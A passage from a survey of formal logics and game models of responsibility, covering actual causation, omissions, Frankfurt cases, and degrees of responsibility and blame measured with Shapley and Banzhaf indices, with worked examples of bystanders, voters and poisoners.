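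Another difficulty comes from the philosopher Manuel Vargas, who argues that in many cases where tracing looks plausible, the agent did not meet the knowledge condition at the earlier time either. The driver, for example, may have had no idea that the radio would ever matter. *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* (Timpe 2018) sets out this problem and tries to answer it. Game models hide the problem by assuming that every player knows the whole tree, including what each source of information would reveal.

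Another reply is to judge agents by what they should have known. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. A doctor who didn't know of the danger is perhaps not to blame. But they note that legal arguments may depend on what the doctor should have known, and the definition can then use that knowledge instead of the doctor's actual knowledge. In a game tree, this means splitting an information set wherever the agent should have been able to tell the points apart. The driver with the radio is then responsible without any appeal to an earlier choice.

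This reply handles unreliable sources and unforeseen dangers better than tracing does, but the modeller must still decide what the agent should have known. Philosophers disagree about this. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, contrasts "volitionism", on which people are culpable for ignorance only if they were aware that they had to inform themselves better, with "attributionism", on which they are culpable whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, rejects the volitionist version of tracing for relying on too narrow an idea of control, and bases culpability on the agent's capacities.

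In some cases the knowledge condition is too harsh. *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo, 2025) discusses two cases from the philosopher Rik Peels. In one, a father gives his daughter a piece of chocolate with no reason to suspect that a stranger has poisoned it. In the other, he has heard on the news that someone is poisoning chocolate in the neighbourhood, and he notices that the bar is open. Peels excuses the father fully in the first case but only partly in the second.

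Under Naumov and Tao's logic, the father is to blame in both cases. He could not tell poisoned chocolate from safe chocolate, but he knew an action that would work, because keeping the chocolate from his daughter would have prevented the poisoning either way. Ignorance excuses an agent in this logic only if it leaves the agent without a safe option. This rule suits an agent who ignores a warning, but it is unfair to one who had no warning. The logic cannot properly represent the unsuspecting father because it assumes that an agent always considers the actual state possible.

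Kubyshkina and colleagues drop that assumption. In their logic, a person is excusably ignorant of a fact if it is true but is not true in any other situation the person considers possible. A statement can also be neither true nor false in a situation, which represents someone who has never thought about it. They add a rule for announcements, so a news report can make excusable ignorance inexcusable. Their logic does not include actions, so it would have to be combined with a game model to determine who could have prevented what.

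### What the judge knows

Even when the agents knew everything they needed to, the person judging them may not know what happened. Yazdanpanah and colleagues assume an all-knowing judge, but outline two alternatives for future work. A *cautious* judge holds a group responsible only if it is responsible in every history that fits the evidence, while a *credulous* judge needs only one such history. They suggest that a court looking for a killer should be cautious, while a doctor looking for the virus behind a death may prefer to be credulous and treat every suspected virus.

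De Giacomo and colleagues are credulous when they judge from the history alone, because they accept an accusation if even one permitted environment strategy supports it. Bulling and Dastani are cautious. When they know only that a state of affairs has occurred, they hold a coalition responsible only if it could have prevented that outcome from every state that might have led to it. A cautious judge protects the innocent but gives agents a reason to leave poor records, since each additional history that fits the evidence is another chance of acquittal.

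## Is being able to prevent an outcome the same as causing it?

Passive and counterfactual responsibility both require that the agent could have prevented the outcome. Philosophers call the idea behind this the principle of alternate possibilities: a person is morally responsible for an action only if that person could have done otherwise. Frankfurt (1969) named the principle in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, but he stated it in order to reject it, and calls it false on the first page. Formal papers still often cite him as support for it. Karimian and colleagues associate the principle with him, and Karimian (2025), in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution*, describes passive responsibility as rooted in it.

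### Black and Jones

In Frankfurt's counterexample, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones is going to decide against the action, Black will use a threat, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain to make him do it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never has to intervene.

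Jones could not have avoided the action, yet he seems exactly as responsible for it as if Black had never existed. Frankfurt explains that Black's readiness to step in played no part in what Jones did. We often accept "I couldn't have done otherwise" as an excuse, but only because we assume that it explains why the person acted. Frankfurt would therefore accept this excuse only from people who acted solely because they could not have done otherwise.

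Jones is a difficult case for the formal definitions. If we hold constant Black's strategy of intervening when necessary, nothing Jones chooses will prevent the action, so he is neither passively nor counterfactually responsible. He is actively responsible if Black is an agent who could have decided not to intervene whatever Jones chose, because Jones's choice guaranteed the action and the action was not inevitable. But Frankfurt points out that a machine or a natural force could take Black's place. If the machine is a fixed part of the model, the action was inevitable, and Jones is not actively responsible either.

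*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes a common reply, the "flicker of freedom". Black must react to some early sign, such as a moment of hesitation, and whether Jones gives that sign is up to Jones. In a formal model, this means judging a more detailed outcome. Jones is passively responsible for "Jones does it without Black's intervention", since hesitating would have made that false. Frankfurt grants that this much is up to Jones. But if the action is a murder, we want to know who is responsible for the death, not for Black taking no part in it.

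Frankfurt's principle concerns moral responsibility, so it need not apply to a model that defines only causal responsibility. His example is harder to dismiss, because Jones plainly caused the death even though he could not have prevented it. A test of who could have prevented an outcome can therefore miss someone who caused it.

### Suzy and Billy

Theories of *actual causation* are meant to identify which events in the actual history contributed to an outcome. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a bottle, both with perfect aim. Suzy's stone arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's flies through the place where the bottle was.

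The simplest test is the *but-for* test, under which an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Suzy's stone breaks the bottle, but her throw fails this test because Billy's stone would have broken it otherwise. This is a case of *pre-emption*, in which one event brings about an outcome before another can.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl deal with such cases using a *structural causal model*, which consists of variables and an equation for each variable that depends on others. Here the equations are:

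- Suzy's stone hits if Suzy throws;
- Billy's stone hits if Billy throws and Suzy's stone does not hit;
- the bottle breaks if either stone hits.

Halpern and Pearl's definition has gone through several versions. In Halpern's modified version, an event or set of events X is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. X and the outcome both occurred;
2. the outcome would not have occurred if X had been different while certain other variables kept their actual values;
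3. no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The variables that keep their actual values are the *witness*. A but-for cause is one that needs no witness.

Billy's stone did not hit the bottle. If we keep that fact fixed and suppose that Suzy does not throw, neither stone hits and the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because without it Suzy's stone still hits the bottle, whatever other facts we keep fixed.

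This result depends on the model having variables for the hits. If its only equation were "the bottle breaks if Suzy throws or Billy throws", the cause would be the two throws together, not either one alone.

### Two assassins and a bodyguard

Baier and colleagues object to singling out Suzy because no one decided that Billy's stone would not hit the bottle, and they want to judge agents only against what other agents might choose. They prove that their causal backward responsibility (the passive notion applied to the smallest groups) coincides with but-for causation. The proof turns a causal model into a game in which each variable is a player and the players move in causal order. This is somewhat at odds with their objection, since it makes even "Billy's stone hits" a player.

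Neither Suzy nor Billy alone is a but-for cause, but the two together are, so Baier and colleagues hold them equally responsible. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) defends this judgment by arguing that both acted in the same way on the same information.

Baier and colleagues support their view by replacing Suzy and Billy with two assassins who shoot someone at the same moment without knowing about each other. They argue that we would hold both morally or legally responsible, even if physics determines which bullet arrives first.

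The assassins seem equally to blame, but perhaps because they had the same intention rather than because both caused the death. Many legal systems distinguish murder from attempted murder, so an assassin whose bullet hit someone already dead might be guilty only of the attempt. The case for treating both people alike is also weaker when neither intended harm. If Suzy and Billy were only careless, it is far from obvious that Billy should pay for half the bottle.

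Another of Baier and colleagues' examples provides a better objection to Halpern and Pearl. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a client's coffee. An old friend of the bodyguard, who wants the bodyguard to seem important, then adds poison, but only because the antidote is already there. The client survives, but would also have survived without the antidote, because the friend would not have added the poison. So the antidote is not a but-for cause of the client's survival. It is an actual cause under Halpern and Pearl's definition, because the client dies if we keep the poisoning fixed and remove the antidote.

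Here we hold an agent's decision fixed, so the complaint about Billy's stone does not apply. The verdict is still odd, because the client was never in danger. The antidote did neutralise the poison in the cup, so the verdict is correct about the chemistry, but it gives the client no reason to thank the bodyguard.

Baier and colleagues also point out that the bottle story leaves out whether Billy's throw depended on Suzy's. If Billy throws only when he sees Suzy throw, Suzy could have saved the bottle by not throwing, so she is causally backward responsible on her own, and Billy is not.

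### Working backwards through the moves

Karimian objects that Halpern and Pearl's reasoning requires an impossible situation, in which Billy throws perfectly, nothing is in the way, and the stone misses. Karimian and colleagues avoid this by working backwards through the moves that the agents actually made. In their model all agents move at once in each step, and one of the available moves is to wait, which has no effect. The procedure is as follows:

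1. Find the step at which the outcome became true and after which it stayed true.
2. Within that step, find a smallest set of moves that would have been enough if everyone else had waited.
3. Take as the new outcome "these moves are possible and would bring about the original outcome", and go back to the first instruction. Stop when no earlier move is needed.

The moves found this way form a *causal chain*. Karimian and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a version of the bottle story in which Suzy has small stones and must hit the bottle twice to break it, while Billy needs only one hit with his large stone. The moves in bold belong to a chain.

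| Step | Suzy | Billy |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | **picks up two stones** | does something else |
| **2** | **throws** | **picks up a stone** |
| **3** | does something else | does something else |
| **4** | **throws** | **throws** |

The bottle breaks at step 4, where either throw would have been enough. Suzy's last throw could break the bottle only because she had already thrown once, and she could throw only because she had picked up the stones. So Suzy's three bold moves form one chain, and Billy's two form another.

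This is a case of *over-determination*, in which more happened than the outcome required. Karimian and colleagues prove that no chain contains both throws at step 4, because a set containing both would not be a smallest one.

They model pre-emption with a different history, in which Suzy throws at steps 2 and 3 and Billy throws at step 4. The bottle is already broken when Billy throws, so his throw belongs to no chain, and there is no need to imagine that his stone misses.

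But the procedure does not settle the original dispute about Suzy and Billy. If both throw in the same step and the model specifies only that a throw breaks the bottle, each throw is enough, so both are causes, as Baier and colleagues would like. To single out Suzy, the modeller must divide time finely enough for her stone to arrive a step earlier. As with the variables for the hits, the verdict depends on how much detail the modeller includes.

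A deeper difference between the two approaches is that causal chains identify what was enough for the outcome, whereas Halpern and Pearl's definition identifies what would have had to be different to prevent it. Suppose a candidate needs six votes out of ten and gets seven. Karimian and colleagues say the causes should be the groups of six supporters, and they credit this answer to Halpern. But the modified definition gives pairs of supporters, because two of them would have had to vote differently for the candidate to lose.

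### The killers, the waiter and the guard

Karimian and colleagues use causal chains to define *causal responsibility*. A coalition is causally responsible for an outcome if all its members made moves, other than waiting, that belong to the same complete chain. A coalition has *combined* responsibility if it is both causally and passively responsible.

They compare these notions in a case of attempted murder. Two killers can each put half a lethal dose of poison in a drink, and a guard can intervene at any time until someone serves it. The outcome, attempted murder, occurs only if someone serves a drink containing both half-doses and the guard does not intervene. Both killers add their poison, a waiter serves the drink, and the guard does nothing. Had the waiter not served it, Killer 2 would have done so in the next step.

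Karimian and colleagues give verdicts for the two killers together, the waiter and the guard. The other rows follow from their definitions.

| Coalition | Causally responsible | Passively responsible | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both killers** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Killer 1 alone** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Killer 2 alone** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Waiter** | yes | no | no |
| **Guard** | no | yes | no |
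| **Both killers and the waiter** | yes | yes | yes |

The waiter contributed to the outcome but could not have prevented it, because Killer 2 was ready to serve the drink. The guard could have prevented it but did not contribute to it. The killers contributed to it and could have prevented it.

Either killer could have prevented the death alone, since the drink needed both doses to be lethal. Each killer therefore meets all three definitions without being treated as part of a pair. The group in the last row qualifies only because the passive notion does not exclude unnecessary members, such as the waiter. Listing only the smallest groups leaves Killer 1 and Killer 2 separately, which is surely right.

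Karimian and colleagues regard the waiter as an innocent bystander. The combined notion also excuses the waiter, but for the wrong reason, which is that Killer 2 was ready to serve the drink and so the waiter could not have prevented the outcome. If Killer 2 had not been ready, the waiter would have had combined responsibility while knowing just as little about the poison. And with Killer 2 ready, the combined notion would excuse even a waiter who knew about the poison and served the drink anyway. This last case matches Frankfurt's example, with the waiter as Jones and Killer 2 as Black. The waiter in the original case is innocent because they did not know about the poison, but the model does not represent what agents know. Karimian and colleagues acknowledge that it needs to include knowledge and intentions.

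### Team plans and driving assistants

Halpern and Pearl's definition can also be applied to teams of agents. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) represents a team's plan as structural equations and uses the definition to identify which agents caused the plan to fail. Suppose a plan requires one robot to unlock a gate and another to drive through it, and the gate stays locked. The first robot's failure is a but-for cause, because unlocking the gate would have let the plan succeed. The second robot's failure to drive through is not a separate fault if it was only waiting for the gate.

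Checking for actual causes can be computationally hard in general. Baier and colleagues note that deciding whether an individual is responsible is in NP under their definition but in a harder class under Halpern and Pearl's. But for many team plans of practical interest, Alechina and colleagues prove that a program can find the causes in polynomial time.

The number of causes is another difficulty with long histories. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies several definitions of actual causation to simulated agents that act repeatedly while each sees only part of the situation. Most of the histories had at least 13 actual causes, too many to be much help to someone who wants to know what went wrong.

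Models of responsibility must also separate agents from other causes. *Causality in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kerkhove, 2025) describes a self-driving car that hits a tree felled by a storm while the driver, who should have been watching the road, is distracted. If an attentive driver or a better car would have avoided the tree, then the driver's distraction, the car's failure and the storm are all but-for causes, but nobody can hold a storm responsible.

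Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, make this separation and connect causation with the power to prevent. They divide the variables of a causal model into those that agents control and those that belong to the environment. They then build a concurrent game structure in which agents move in causal order and each move sets the value of one variable. An agent that follows the causal model sets its variable to the value given by the variable's equation, based on the earlier moves.

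Their example is a car with a human driver, an obstacle detector and a driving assistant. There is an obstacle ahead and the driver is not paying attention. The driver and the detector move first, and the assistant moves after them:

| What changes | Driver | Detector | Assistant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | drives on | signals | brakes | no collision |
| **The detector fails** | drives on | silent | drives on | collision |
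| **The assistant fails** | drives on | signals | drives on | collision |
| **The driver brakes** | brakes | signals | brakes | no collision |

The detector's signal and the assistant's braking are each but-for causes of there being no collision. In the game, the detector and the assistant are also the agents that could each have produced a collision while the others followed their equations. Kerkhove and colleagues state the general rule that a group's actions are a but-for cause of an outcome exactly when the group has a strategy that avoids the outcome while everyone else follows the causal model.

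The equivalence also requires that no smaller group has such a strategy. For example, the driver and the detector together could produce a collision, but they are not a cause as a pair because the detector could do it alone. With this condition added, the result agrees with Baier and colleagues' theorem. Being able to prevent an outcome is then the same as being a but-for cause of it, as long as "able to prevent" means able to prevent it given how the others would in fact have behaved. The two are no longer the same if the group must be able to prevent the outcome whatever the others do.

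For actual causes that need a witness, the connection is looser. Suzy has no strategy that saves the bottle in the original game, because Billy will throw. She has one only in a game where we have fixed the fact that Billy's stone does not hit. We must know the witness in advance to build that game, so the result cannot be used to discover such causes, as Kerkhove and colleagues acknowledge.

Kerkhove and colleagues also show that if an action is a cause and the witness consists only of agents' actions, the agents in the cause and the witness together have a strategy that avoids the outcome in the original game. For example, the bodyguard and the assassin could together have killed the client by using the poison without the antidote. Kerkhove and colleagues also state the converse, but it fails unless the agents in the witness keep to their actual actions. Suzy and Billy could together have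 saved the bottle by not throwing, but this does not make Billy's throw a cause.

### Doing nothing

The definitions differ most clearly on omissions. In a structural causal model, "the guard intervenes" is a variable like any other, and an omission means that this variable has the value "false". The attempted murder would not have happened if the guard had intervened, so the guard's inaction is a but-for cause of it. Karimian and colleagues, by contrast, hold that doing nothing is never an actual cause. In their model, a doctor whose absence leads to a patient's death may be passively responsible but is not causally responsible.

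Their view preserves an important difference between poisoning a drink and failing to stop someone else from serving it. The but-for test loses this difference because it counts the inaction of anyone in the model who could have intervened as a cause, including that of a customer who could have knocked over the glass.

But excluding omissions also excludes some people who did act. Suppose an accomplice locks the guard in a cupboard, and the guard would otherwise have prevented the crime. The causal chains contain only moves that were needed given what the others actually did. Since the guard made no move to intervene, the poisoning and the serving were enough, so locking the cupboard belongs to no chain and the accomplice is not causally responsible. The but-for test correctly includes the accomplice, because the crime would have failed without the lock.

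The but-for test can also show how one person's inaction affects another's. In an example from Baier and colleagues, a car accident leaves three people in urgent need of first aid. Four bystanders arrive one after another, and each can help one person, but only the first does. If the other three would not have helped whatever anyone else did, two of them would have had to act differently for everyone to receive aid, so the responsible groups are the pairs. Now suppose the fourth bystander would have helped if the third had. The third is then responsible alone, because by helping one person, the third would have led the fourth to help the other. The second and fourth are still responsible as a pair. Under Karimian and colleagues' definition, none of the three is causally responsible, since none did anything.

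The power to prevent an outcome seems to matter more for omissions than for acts. Suppose the guard decides not to intervene, unaware that someone has locked the only door to the room where the victim is drinking. The decision may be callous, but the guard is not responsible for the crime, because intervening would have been impossible. Jones also had no alternative, yet he is responsible for what he did. This counts against the combined notion, which requires both a contribution and the power to prevent. It would be better to treat contribution as the ground for responsibility for acts, and the power to prevent as the ground for responsibility for omissions.

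Even then, the power to prevent an outcome is not a strong enough basis for responsibility by itself, since the guard and the customer both had it, but preventing the crime was the guard's job. Karimian and colleagues suggest adding obligations to their model for this reason, so that when a child gets muddy, a daycare worker bears more responsibility than the other bystanders.

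## How is responsibility divided among agents in degrees?

The definitions so far classify each agent as either responsible or not, which can hide large differences in degree. If a candidate wins a vote among eleven people by 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone. If the candidate wins by 11–0, no single supporter could have changed it, although all eleven contributed. Most people would say that a supporter is less responsible for the 11–0 win than for the 6–5 win. To express this, a model has to assign each agent a number, and the available methods differ in what that number measures.

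### How close an agent was to being decisive

Chockler and Halpern start from actual causation. An act that is not a cause of the outcome has *degree of responsibility* 0. A cause has degree 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act alone. (They use the original version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, which allows other variables to take values they did not actually have.)

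After a 6–5 win, a switch by any one of the winner's supporters would reverse the result, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. After an 11–0 win, five other voters would have to switch sides before one more switch could reverse the result, so each supporter has degree 1/6. For a 1001–0 win, the degree is 1/501. Anyone who voted for the loser has degree 0.

These degrees are not shares of a total, since they add up to 6 for the six supporters in the close vote and to 11/6 for the eleven in the unanimous vote. The degree measures how much backup there was, and Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to check fault tolerance. If a system needs an event to happen once and three of its states each produce that event, each state has degree 1/3, and the system still works if any two fail.

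The degree of responsibility, like the judgments of causation it builds on, depends on how much detail the model includes. In the model of the broken bottle without variables for the hits, Suzy's throw has degree 1/2, because it would be decisive only if Billy did not throw. With those variables, its degree is 1. Chockler and Halpern note that one may want to exclude situations in which a perfectly accurate throw misses, which would return the degree to 1/2.

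Each change also counts as one, regardless of its size. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes one voter who has a single vote and another who controls 1,000 votes and may split them. The first voter has degree 1/2, because one change, splitting the 1,000 votes evenly, would make the single vote decisive. If the second voter had to cast all 1,000 votes the same way, the first could never be decisive and would have degree 0.

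The degree of responsibility takes the facts as known. Chockler and Halpern's *degree of blame* is the degree of responsibility that an agent should have expected before acting, given what the agent believed. Suppose Suzy thinks that four situations are equally likely:

| Situation | Degree of responsibility if Suzy throws |
|---|---|
| **Billy has already broken the bottle** | 0 |
| **Both stones will hit at the same moment** | 1/2 |
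| **Suzy's stone will hit first** | 1 |
| **Billy will not throw** | 1 |

Her degree of blame for the broken bottle is the average, 5/8.

An agent's degree of blame can differ from its degree of responsibility. In a firing squad of ten, one rifle has live bullets and the others have blanks, and nobody knows which is which. When all ten fire and the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10. If the marksman with the live bullets had been certain that he had blanks, he would have full responsibility and no blame.

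### What it would have cost to act differently

Chockler and Halpern do not account for how hard it would have been for an agent to act differently. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) adds this factor. In its example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob did nothing and Tom died, but few people would blame Bob.

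To find out how blameworthy an agent is for doing *a* rather than *a*′, one multiplies two numbers:

- how much more likely the outcome was under *a* than under *a*′, or 0 if it was no more likely;
- (N − extra cost)/N, where the extra cost is how much more *a*′ would have cost the agent than *a*, or 0 if it would have cost no more.

N is larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less the costs matter. The *degree of blameworthiness* is the highest result for any alternative *a*′. Suppose N is 100 and Tom is sure to die if Bob does nothing. Bob could certainly save Tom by giving up his own life, at a cost of 95, so this alternative contributes 1 × 0.05 = 0.05. If Bob could also have cut the probability of Tom's death to 0.4 by throwing a rope, at a cost of 10, that alternative contributes 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Bob's degree of blameworthiness is then 0.54, for not throwing the rope.

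The probabilities may be those the agent should have had, as in Chockler and Halpern's case of the doctor. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer to use these probabilities for a drunk driver who felt sure of getting home safely.

The measure works less well for praise. If Bob does nothing and Tom lives, Bob has a degree of responsibility of 1 for Tom's survival, because Bob could have shot him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore compare a praiseworthy act only with a default, usually doing nothing, and require that the agent intended the good result.

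It also works poorly for groups. In a version of the tragedy of the commons, a hundred fishermen live by a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten fishermen overfish. Each believes that ten others will almost certainly overfish, and all hundred do. One fisherman's restraint would have mattered only if exactly nine others had overfished, which each rightly considered very unlikely. Each is therefore almost blameless, although together they destroyed the lake's fish. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is not much higher, at 1/91 for each fisherman, because ninety others would have had to hold back before his choice became decisive.

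### Blame for a group, shared among its members

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, respond by first judging the group and then dividing its blame among the members. A group's blameworthiness depends on how much coordination could have lowered the probability of the outcome and on what coordination would have cost. If no two fishermen speak the same language, coordination is very costly and the group has little blame. If they could easily have agreed on a fine for overfishing, the group's blameworthiness may be close to 1.

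To divide the blame, Friedenberg and Halpern impose three requirements:

- **Efficiency:** the members' degrees add up to the blame of the whole group.
- **Symmetry:** renaming the agents changes nothing.
- **Strong monotonicity:** if an agent adds at least as much to the blame of every group in one scenario as in another, the agent's own degree is at least as high in that scenario.

H. P. Young proved in 1985 that only one rule meets all three: the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. If agents join a group one at a time, an agent's Shapley value is the amount it adds on joining, averaged over every order in which the agents could join. A hundred interchangeable fishermen with a total blame of 1 get 1/100 each.

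Friedenberg and Halpern illustrate the method with a committee of seven. A bill needs four votes, everybody thinks it should pass, and it fails because members 1 to 5 vote against it, hoping that others will carry it. Member 1 thought that each of the other six would vote for it with probability 0.6, which gave it a 54% chance. She also thought that n members acting together could raise everyone's probability by 5n percentage points through social pressure, at a cost of 100n. Pressure from all seven would have raised the bill's chance to 99.8%, a gain of 0.453. After a deduction for the cost of 700, the group's blame is 0.390. (The published figures fit N = 5,000.)

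The other members differ from member 1 in one respect each:

| Member | Difference from member 1 | Group's blame | Member's own blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | none; changing her own vote would have cost 2,000 | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| **2** | changing her own vote would have cost only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| **3** | thought pressure less effective (3n points) | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| **4** | thought pressure more expensive (150n) | 0.361 | 0.068 |
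| **5** | thought the others only 40% likely to vote for the bill | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| **6** | voted for the bill | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Most of these results are sensible. Member 2 could have changed her vote more easily, so she is more to blame for not doing so. Member 3 is more to blame than member 1, even though the group is less to blame, because her own vote mattered more if pressure was weak. Member 6 voted the right way but is still slightly to blame because she could have pressured the others.

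However, each row uses that member's own beliefs and costs, so the figures in the last column are not shares of a single total. To divide one amount of blame among the seven, somebody has to decide whose beliefs and costs to use. Friedenberg and Halpern leave this open, but suggest that one option could be society's view of what a reasonable agent would believe.

Efficiency is also open to question. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a stew whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so that no ingredient contributes a definite amount. On this view, a group can be to blame for something even if there is no correct way to divide the blame.

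### The bystanders, step by step

Baier and colleagues also use the Shapley value, but they give each group a value of 1 if it contains a responsible coalition under the chosen definition, and 0 otherwise. As agents join a group one at a time, exactly one of them raises its value from 0 to 1. An agent's share of responsibility is the proportion of possible joining orders in which that agent does so. The shares add up to 1, unless the outcome was inevitable or no group could have been sure of preventing it.

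In their example of a car accident, only the first of four bystanders helps one of the three victims. If nobody would have followed another's example, the minimal groups that could have saved everyone were any two of bystanders 2, 3 and 4. If bystander 4 would have followed bystander 3, the minimal groups were bystander 3 alone, and bystanders 2 and 4 together.

Bystander 1 never makes a difference, so only the six possible orders of the other three matter. For each order, the table shows who completes a group that could have saved everyone.

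| Order of joining | Nobody follows an example | Bystander 4 would have followed 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **2, 3, 4** | 3 | 3 |
| **2, 4, 3** | 4 | 4 |
| **3, 2, 4** | 2 | 3 |
| **3, 4, 2** | 4 | 3 |
| **4, 2, 3** | 2 | 2 |
| **4, 3, 2** | 3 | 3 |

If nobody follows an example, bystanders 2, 3 and 4 each complete the group in two of the six orders, so the shares of the four bystanders are 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. If bystander 4 would have followed bystander 3, then bystander 3 completes the group in four orders and bystanders 2 and 4 in one each, so the shares are 0, 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Bystander 3 now bears most of the responsibility because they failed to set an example. The orders are used only for averaging and don't represent the order in which the bystanders arrived.

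Baier and colleagues also consider a history in which bystanders 1 and 3 help and 2 and 4 do not. Under their strategic notion, which requires a guaranteed way to prevent the deaths, they assign bystander 4 the whole share, because 4 could see that one more helper was enough. But bystanders 2 and 3 also meet the definition as a pair, because once bystander 1 had helped, they could have guaranteed that everyone survived, whatever 4 did. Including this pair changes the shares to 2/3 for bystander 4 and 1/6 each for 2 and 3. Even bystander 3, who helped, has a share because, as in the secret ballot, the strategic notion does not depend on how the members of a group acted.

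### Degree or share?

Chockler and Halpern's degree can be translated into this setting as 1 divided by the size of the smallest responsible group that includes the agent. If bystander 4 would have followed 3's example, the degrees for bystanders 1 to 4 are 0, 1/2, 1 and 1/2.

In the extended game of matching pennies, Players 1 and 3 could together guarantee a match, and so could Players 2 and 3. All three players have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, even though Player 3 is in both groups, because the degree ignores how many such groups an agent belongs to. The Shapley shares are 1/6 for Player 1, 1/6 for Player 2 and 2/3 for Player 3. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* explains that the shares are preferable because an agent with many possible partners depends less on any one of them.

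However, an agent's share does not measure how close the agent was to being decisive. The table below applies both measures to a winning candidate's supporters, with the other votes held fixed.

| Result | Degree of each supporter | Share of each supporter |
|---|---|---|
| **11–0** | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| **7–4** | 1/2 | 1/7 |
| **6–5** | 1 | 1/6 |
| **6–1** | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Each supporter's share is 1 divided by the number of supporters, so it is 1/7 in the 7–4 vote (Baier and colleagues print 1/4). The share is the same for a 6–5 win, which any one supporter could have prevented, as for a 6–1 win, which would have taken three supporters to prevent.

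Shares also shrink as more people become involved. If nine bystanders had stood idle instead of three, each would have a share of 1/9, although each would have behaved just as badly. Each bystander's degree of responsibility would still be 1/2, since any two of them could have saved the remaining victims. Baier and colleagues warn that their shares are meant only for comparing players within one game, whereas Chockler and Halpern designed the degree to compare cases. Shares suit dividing a bill for damages, but they are a misleading measure of how badly someone behaved, because an agent can reduce its share by acting in a larger crowd.

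The two approaches sometimes produce the same number for different reasons. Each member of the firing squad has a strategic share of 1/10 because the squad could have been sure of sparing the prisoner only if all ten had held their fire. Each member's degree of blame is also 1/10. If one marksman had thought it 50% likely that his rifle had the live bullets, his degree of blame would be 1/2, but his share would still be 1/10.

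### Other indices, and the cost of computing them

The Shapley value is one of several *power indices*, which political scientists and economists use to measure voters' influence. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (2025) describes the two best-known ones. The Shapley–Shubik index, which is the Shapley value applied to voting, treats all orders in which agents could join a group as equally likely. The *Banzhaf index* treats all groups as equally likely and measures how often a randomly chosen group would succeed with the agent but fail without it.

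For the bystanders, the results are:

| Bystander | Shapley, nobody follows | Banzhaf, nobody follows | Shapley, 4 would have followed 3 | Banzhaf, 4 would have followed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| **3** | 1/3 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 3/8 |
| **4** | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/8 |

Both indices rank the bystanders in the same way, but bystander 3 has four times as much responsibility as bystander 2 on the Shapley value and three times as much on the Banzhaf index. The Banzhaf figures also do not add up to 1. Nothing in the story of the accident favours counting orders, as the Shapley value does, over counting groups, as the Banzhaf index does, so the exact fractions are less trustworthy than the ranking.

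Calculating any such index directly takes a lot of computation. Twenty agents can join in more than two billion billion orders. One can instead go through the groups and weight each by its size, but sixty agents form more than a billion billion groups. Baier and colleagues can check a single group quickly, but they place computing a share in #P, the class of problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem. Computing Chockler and Halpern's degree means searching for the fewest changes rather than counting. When every variable has two values, a program can find the degree with a few queries to a solver for NP problems. With more values, the solver must handle a harder class of problems.

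Later work applies the Shapley value to software. Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025), in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*, treat each state of a program as an agent that chooses what happens next. Given a run that ended in failure, they fix the choices made along it, let one group of states choose freely and ask whether the program could then have avoided the failure. States that the run never visited either help to avoid the failure (the "optimistic" version) or try to bring it about (the "pessimistic" version). In the optimistic version, only states on the failed run can have a positive share of responsibility.

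When the failure is reaching a bad state, a program can compute optimistic shares in polynomial time, but computing pessimistic shares is as hard as any problem in #P. Baier, Klatt and colleagues therefore developed a method that only identifies which states have a positive share. This was several orders of magnitude faster on large models with few responsible states, and they used it to locate an error in a model of a medical laboratory.

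*Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (2024) extends the approach to programs made up of separate actors, and Mu and Najib use a Shapley-based degree of responsibility in games with chance. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) divides a team's score among agents built on language models, and an agent's share can be negative if its presence makes the team do worse. Friedenberg and Halpern's blame cannot be negative, because they assume that a group could always have done at least as much to avoid the outcome as any smaller group within it.

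### Which requirements can a measure meet?

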